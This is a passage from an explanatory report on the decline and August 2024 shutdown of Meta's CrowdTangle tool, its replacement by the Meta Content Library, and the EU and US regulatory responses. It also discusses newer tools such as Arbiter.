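Some independent evidence suggests that the way Facebook counted mattered. In The Markup's panel of volunteers, several right-wing sites had risen sharply when repeat views were counted. The panel seems to have matched Facebook's users reasonably well, at least for the most popular sites. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compares the panel's data with Facebook's own list for July to September 2021. When The Markup counted each of its 1,315 panelists once per site, as Facebook did, 19 of Facebook's top 20 domains fell within the panel's top 39. The exception was PayPal,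 probably because people shared its links in private posts, which the panel's software didn't collect.

Repeat views still don't show how exposure varies from person to person, which is what Boland wanted to know. CrowdTangle couldn't have shown this either, because it had no data on individual users. To measure it, outsiders would need either access to Facebook's private data or a large panel of their own.

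### Missing posts and a closed door

While Facebook was promoting its reports, researchers discovered that many posts were missing from CrowdTangle's data. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool* credits the discovery to a team co-led by Damon McCoy that included Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and researchers from Université Grenoble Alpes in France. The team had been trying to study what Facebook had taken down for breaking its rules. When they compared two versions of their CrowdTangle data on US news outlets, they found that about 30 percent of the posts from the days around January 6, 2021 were missing, according to Audacy's *Facebook said it accidentally removed thousands of January 6 riot posts*.

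The posts had been unavailable in CrowdTangle since at least May 2021. Facebook blamed an accidental error involving a data limit in its transparency tools and said it had fixed the problem. The researchers believed tens of thousands of posts were still missing. According to Raw Story's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*, Facebook replied that all the original posts were available on the site itself. A spokesperson said about 80 percent of the posts the researchers had flagged did not belong in CrowdTangle, because users had deleted them or made them private. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different posts.

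The best evidence on the cause is in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* (Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers downloaded their data again after the fix and recovered 627,946 posts, most of them from August 2020 or the weeks after December 24, 2020. They found no strong bias by politics or by a publisher's record on misinformation, and the trends in their results stayed much the same. Facebook's explanation that the cause was an accident is probably right, because a deliberate attempt to hide January 6 would be unlikely to remove posts from the previous August.

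CrowdTangle supplied only the latest view count for a video, so the researchers couldn't recover the earlier counts they had missed because of the fault. They had to leave about 46,000 videos out of that part of their study. Users also learned that the tool could lose a substantial share of its data for months without warning. Edelson said that if Facebook had known and told no one, researchers "should be pretty concerned about that fact".

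In January 2022 Meta stopped letting new users join, though existing company accounts could still add people. A spokesperson cited "staffing constraints" and said the tool had recently moved again, to a new data and transparency team, according to Reuters' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022). Meta had caused at least part of that shortage by breaking up the old team nine months earlier. AlgorithmWatch cites reports that in February the company began a formal process to close CrowdTangle, then held off while the EU negotiated its Digital Services Act.

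People kept using CrowdTangle because they had nothing better. On May 17, 2022, as several states held primaries, Jesse Littlewood of the voter advocacy group Common Cause used it to find dozens of posts showing a "Wanted" poster that falsely accused a woman in Gwinnett County, Georgia, of illegally dropping off ballots. Littlewood alerted Facebook and Twitter. Alba reported the case for Bloomberg in *Meta pulls support for tool used to keep misinformation in check*, along with the news that Meta was expected to scrap CrowdTangle eventually. Meta wouldn't give a date, but promised researchers "even more valuable" tools.

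By then a bare-bones engineering team was struggling to keep CrowdTangle running. Jordan Wildon of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AlgorithmWatch that he would avoid the tool if he could find another way to do his work. Efforts by the news agency AFP to train other journalists to use it had stalled.

### Silverman's case for making disclosure compulsory

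When Silverman testified on May 4, 2022, he described CrowdTangle as "slowly dying". Meta was not taking on new partners, had not released a major update in over a year, and no longer had the global partnerships team that used to work with outside users. He mainly argued that this would keep happening wherever disclosure was voluntary.

Silverman said that sharing data gives a company's critics material, and that companies that share nothing escape nearly all of the criticism. He named YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat as companies that benefited in this way. Facebook executives had noticed, and often discussed whether it would be better to do nothing too. According to Platformer's *How platform researchers convinced the Senate*, Silverman also argued that other companies had become less willing to try anything similar after seeing CrowdTangle embarrass Facebook.

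Silverman said that each time critics used CrowdTangle against Facebook, it became harder for his team to get resources or launch features, and skeptical executives had another argument. Advocacy groups, for example, cited CrowdTangle in critical reports on Facebook's handling of climate misinformation. Another of his examples, the White House's use of the data in July 2021 to accuse Facebook of "killing people", came too late to explain the team's breakup in April.

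His argument fits what Boland said about the lack of any legal requirement, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. Facebook had supported CrowdTangle for more than four years while its rivals offered almost nothing, so the incentive to disclose nothing already existed. The bad press around the 2020 election seems to have made executives act on it.

Silverman told the senators that no single tool or data set would be enough. He asked for a law that would cover as many of these as possible:

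- tools like CrowdTangle for following the most influential public accounts in real time
- secure ways to share privacy-sensitive data with carefully vetted researchers
- archives of removed content that matters to the public interest
- information about all advertising, not just political and social ads
- legal and financial protection for people who collect data from platforms in the public interest by scraping, or copying it automatically from web pages
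- access for professional auditors to study how algorithms are designed
- samples of content that give a picture of the whole platform
- reports that use the same definitions and accounting methods across the industry

Several of these would have filled gaps in CrowdTangle. An archive of removed posts could have let Edelson's group study Facebook's removals directly instead of comparing older and newer copies of CrowdTangle's data. A sample of content from the whole platform could have let outsiders check Schultz's claims about what people saw, which they could never do with CrowdTangle.

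## The shutdown of August 2024 and what replaced the tool

On March 14, 2024, Meta told CrowdTangle's users that it would close the tool on August 14. The company had already broken up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and stopped admitting new users in 2022. Until the closing date, users could still follow posts in real time and download historical data, but they couldn't add colleagues to their accounts. Meta said in an FAQ that it would fix only bugs that affected a lot of people.

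Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, a searchable database of public Facebook and Instagram posts, with an API for analyzing them in bulk. Researchers had to apply for access and belong to an academic or nonprofit institution, which ruled out most newsrooms.

### Meta's reasons

In the FAQ, Meta mainly explained the closure by saying that its data products were "evolving alongside technology and regulatory changes". Meta had designed the library to meet new legal requirements for sharing data as well as its own privacy and security standards, and closing CrowdTangle would free up resources for it. Meta repeated the points about regulation and privacy in its closure notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024). It also called the old tool "hard to maintain", according to Arab News' *Meta discontinues misinformation monitoring tool amid concerns over Hebrew moderation* (2024).

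Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who gave a further reason, that using CrowdTangle for research on misinformation "may have caused confusion, as it was not designed to measure 'reach'". Facebook executives had made the same complaint about Kevin Roose's top-ten lists in 2020. The complaint was accurate, but by then Silverman's team had already tested adding reach data to CrowdTangle, and Facebook never released the feature.

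The most important of the new regulations was the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. That requirement explains why Meta built the library, but not why it had to close CrowdTangle. The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, soon began investigating whether the closure was part of a breach. Nieman Lab reported that Meta had kept CrowdTangle online until it believed it could comply with the DSA without it, which fits earlier reports that Meta had put off the closure in 2022 because of the law.

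Meta's argument about resources is easier to accept, since running two tools takes more engineers than running one. But Meta had kept very few staff on CrowdTangle for years, and those asking for a delay wanted less than six more months.

### The requests for a delay

In March 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, asked Meta in a letter to keep CrowdTangle running until January 2025. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that several dozen groups and individual academics had signed it. GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* gives a later count of more than 100 watchdog groups and others. By the day of the closure, more than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions against it, according to Mozilla figures that Kerr cited.

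Mozilla's signatories warned that the closure would silence "almost all outside efforts" to identify and prevent political disinformation, incitement to violence and online harassment. That was an exaggeration, because Meta was already giving its fact-checking partners and some researchers access to the library. The warning was more accurate for journalists at commercial news organizations, who weren't eligible for access.

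In May, dozens of civil society groups sent a similar letter asking Meta to keep the tool until at least January, so that people could use it before and after the US presidential election. The groups included Human Rights Watch, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and New York University's Center for Social Media & Politics. A bipartisan group of US senators and representatives also wrote to ask for a delay.

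Melanie Smith, director of research at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, said that closing CrowdTangle in a year when almost half the world's population was expected to vote would "severely limit independent oversight of harms", the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Ulrike Klinger, who holds a chair in digital democracy at the European New School of Digital Studies, told Nieman Lab that Meta's emails to researchers contained almost no guidance on what to do next. She asked why the company hadn't moved CrowdTangle's users directly to the Meta Content Library, or at least sent them a link to the application form.

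Meta shut down CrowdTangle on the date it had announced. The week before, Nick Clegg wrote in a blog post that the company was gathering feedback from "hundreds of researchers" to make the library easier to use. He told Axios he hoped people would see the library as "a very good-faith effort". On August 14 Meta said that CrowdTangle didn't give a complete picture of its platforms and that the new tools were more comprehensive. In the replies that Ortutay and Kerr reported, the company defended the library but didn't explain why CrowdTangle couldn't stay up for another five months.

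Before the 2020 presidential election, CrowdTangle set up a dedicated hub for following election posts, according to Engadget, and Facebook gave state officials their own displays. In 2024, by contrast, Meta closed the tool 83 days before the vote. The state election officials whom Facebook had recruited in 2020 to look for misleading posts probably wouldn't have qualified for the replacement, because their offices were neither universities nor nonprofits.

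### How the library compares with CrowdTangle

The table compares CrowdTangle with the library as it was around the time of the closure.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Newsrooms, researchers, fact-checkers and other groups | Approved researchers at academic or nonprofit institutions, and Meta's fact-checking partners |
| Number of users | Tens of thousands | Several hundred |
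| Audience figures | Views of videos only | Views of posts |
| Speed | Real time | Delayed, according to researchers |
| Downloads | Current and historical data | Restricted |
| Publishing personal data | Journalists could name the accounts they found | Not allowed |

CrowdTangle was never completely open. Nieman Lab says it didn't require an application, but Meta's FAQ includes advice for researchers whose CrowdTangle applications were still pending. Vetting for the Meta Content Library is stricter, and Meta shares it with the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a data archive at the University of Michigan that reviews applications independently.

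The best available evidence on how that process worked in its first months is a small survey described in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024). The Coalition for Independent Technology Research questioned 36 people from 34 organizations in May 2024. Eleven had applied for access to the library, and four had received it. Thirty-two of the 36 expected the closure to hinder their work, and one academic institution said it would probably stop studying Facebook. These figures can't be generalized to all CrowdTangle users, because the coalition was campaigning against the closure and people who relied heavily on the tool were presumably more likely to respond.

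The respondents also complained that they couldn't use the library to track the accounts of individual public figures. CrowdTangle's users had routinely done this by putting politicians' Pages on a list. Researchers told The Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that they couldn't search the library by geographic area and that it capped the number of results. They also couldn't download data, even public posts by elected officials. Meta's privacy argument seems weak for those posts, because politicians publish them for everyone to read, but it is stronger for private individuals whose posts happen to spread.

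The most striking comparison of the two tools' results is weak evidence. Brandi Geurkink, the coalition's executive director, told Engadget that researchers had "anecdotally" reported getting fewer than 50 results in the library for searches that had returned hundreds in CrowdTangle. She didn't give the search terms, dates or accounts. The library might have been missing posts, or the two tools could have covered different accounts or matched keywords differently. A proper test would have required running identical searches in both while CrowdTangle was still online.

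One clear advantage of the library is that it includes view counts for ordinary posts. Views are closer to impressions than to reach, but they would have answered much of the executives' criticism of Roose's lists. When CrowdTangle closed, the library also had a threshold of 25,000 followers, so it was no better for studying what ordinary users posted. In July 2026 Facebook tested public view counts, which would let people see some of this audience data without applying for access.

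Rebekah Tromble, head of a George Washington University institute that studies data and democracy, thought the library could become a powerful tool. "But we're not there at the moment," she said in 2024, adding that Meta had a record of making big promises to researchers and then backtracking. Iyer acknowledges that Meta made some improvements in response to feedback before the closure.

### What journalists lost

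Meta recommended that commercial newsrooms use the Insights feature in Meta Business Suite, its software for managing organizations' accounts on its platforms, or paid tools from other companies, such as NewsWhip and Meltwater. Reporters could apply for access to the Meta Content Library if they did research and were affiliated with a qualifying nonprofit or academic institution.

Even then, they might not be able to publish what they found. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism objected that the library's rules allowed users to publish graphs, tables and other "research outputs" but no personal data. A reporter who used it to find someone inciting violence could not name that person. The Bureau, itself a nonprofit newsroom, didn't know when CrowdTangle closed whether it would qualify.

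This rule may matter more to journalists than any missing search feature. An academic studying thousands of posts can usually do without names, but Rappler's work on disinformation in the Philippines, for example, depended on identifying the accounts behind it.

### The European case

On April 30, 2024, six weeks after Meta announced the closure, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company under the DSA. It was concerned in part that outsiders lacked a tool to monitor public debate and elections in real time. It said Meta was winding down CrowdTangle "without an adequate replacement", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU probes Meta's political content policies*. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, said he suspected Meta of failing to provide such tools to "researchers, journalists and election stakeholders", EU Reporter wrote.

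The Commission was particularly worried about the European Parliament elections that June, when CrowdTangle was still running but only for existing users. The proceedings also covered researchers' access to public data more generally. Kroet (2024) reported that on August 16, two days after the closure, the Commission asked Meta who could use the library, how they applied, and what data and functions they got.

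More than a year later, on October 24, 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Public data is what anyone can see on a platform, such as a post's likes and comments. The Commission thought the companies' procedures and tools made this data harder for researchers to get and left them with partial or unreliable results. The law firm Slaughter and May explains the finding in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

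The finding gives some official support to the complaints from 2024, but it isn't a ruling, and Meta has the right to examine the evidence and reply. In a statement quoted in DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025), the company said it "disagrees with any suggestion" that it had broken the law. It said it had changed its data access tools since the DSA took effect and was confident that they met the legal requirements. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

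On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta, which settled part of the case. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the commitments concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. They don't cover data access. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, wrote that the finding on researchers' access was still unresolved.

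The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that the Commission also closed two other lines of investigation on the same day. The article doesn't identify them, but it lists a real-time election-monitoring tool among the issues still under investigation. The Commission was therefore still investigating the gap CrowdTangle had left more than two years after the tool closed. On December 3 it added a preliminary finding about scam advertisements, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

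A similar case against X, formerly Twitter, is further along. The Commission decided that X had broken the DSA, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan for complying with its duties on transparency and researchers' data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A final decision against Meta might lead to a similar plan.

Even if the Commission won completely on data access, that would not bring back CrowdTangle for everyone who used it. The duty to share public data benefits only certain researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. Separate rules, in force since October 29, 2025, let vetted researchers request non-public data. In principle, they could use it to measure how much harmful material the most exposed users see, which is what Brian Boland wanted to know.

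### The American bill

No comparable US law required Meta to keep CrowdTangle or replace it. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, want to change that with the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which was circulating as a discussion draft by January 2022. They reintroduced it on January 7, 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

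*Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) outlines the bill's main provisions. Independent researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research. If the agency approved a project, the platforms would have to make it possible, subject to strict privacy protections.

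The bill would also make platforms continuously publish information, including real-time data about viral content, a comprehensive library of ads, statistics on content moderation, and descriptions of their ranking algorithms. It would protect researchers from legal liability for automatically collecting public information from the platforms, as long as they followed privacy rules.

Of the bill's requirements, the one for real-time data most resembles CrowdTangle. Platforms would have to make the data available to researchers and the public, so a reporter at a commercial newspaper could presumably use it without joining a university. Covering companies that never offered a similar tool would also address Brandon Silverman's complaint that voluntary disclosure punishes the company that discloses. Silverman has endorsed the bill, which contains much of what he asked the Senate for in 2022.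 How useful the data would be depends on details such as what counts as viral and whether platforms have to report views as well as engagement.

### Arbiter

Some newsrooms have turned to AI tools to replace CrowdTangle. A leading one is Arbiter, built by the nonprofit research lab SimPPL, which began bringing in news organizations in early 2026. Its users include the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado, and Rappler, which had used CrowdTangle. People from more than 100 organizations have registered.

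CrowdTangle's users searched for words or accounts and got a list of posts. With Arbiter, a journalist asks a question, and the software chooses search terms, groups similar posts, extracts their claims and follows those claims across Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit, Bluesky and 4chan. Swapneel Mehta, SimPPL's co-founder, wants it to help reporters notice a story before it spreads widely. CrowdTangle's "overperforming" ranking could identify a post only after people had started responding to it.

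The most detailed example of Arbiter's use comes from Mongolia. Duuya Baatar, co-founder of a media nonprofit called Nest Center, asked the tool about a Supreme Court ruling that had struck down a ban on spreading "false information". It found posts from several small Facebook accounts suggesting that lawmakers might replace the ban with provisions on libel and defamation. Baatar dismissed the idea, but weeks later parliament announced a working group on those issues. According to *AI tool Arbiter tracks emerging disinformation* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the episode increased Baatar's confidence in the tool. This single success does not show how often Arbiter's leads prove unfounded.

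Arbiter's biggest weakness is its supply of data. CrowdTangle belonged to Facebook and drew on the company's own systems, but SimPPL has to combine data from the platforms' official APIs with data sets donated by academics and material from companies that scrape social media. SimPPL went through months of review to get access to the APIs, which still limit how much it can request. Its lawyers are examining the legal risks of its other methods. Arbiter is only partly independent of the platforms, because a platform could cut off its API access, though GIJN stresses the value of a tool built independently of them.

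Arbiter is free while SimPPL tests it, but the lab hasn't worked out how to fund it afterward without charging newsrooms more than they can afford.

Baatar doesn't consider Arbiter a full replacement for CrowdTangle. She told Nieman Lab that Arbiter is good for seeing broad patterns, but that Meta's library is still better for finding a specific post.
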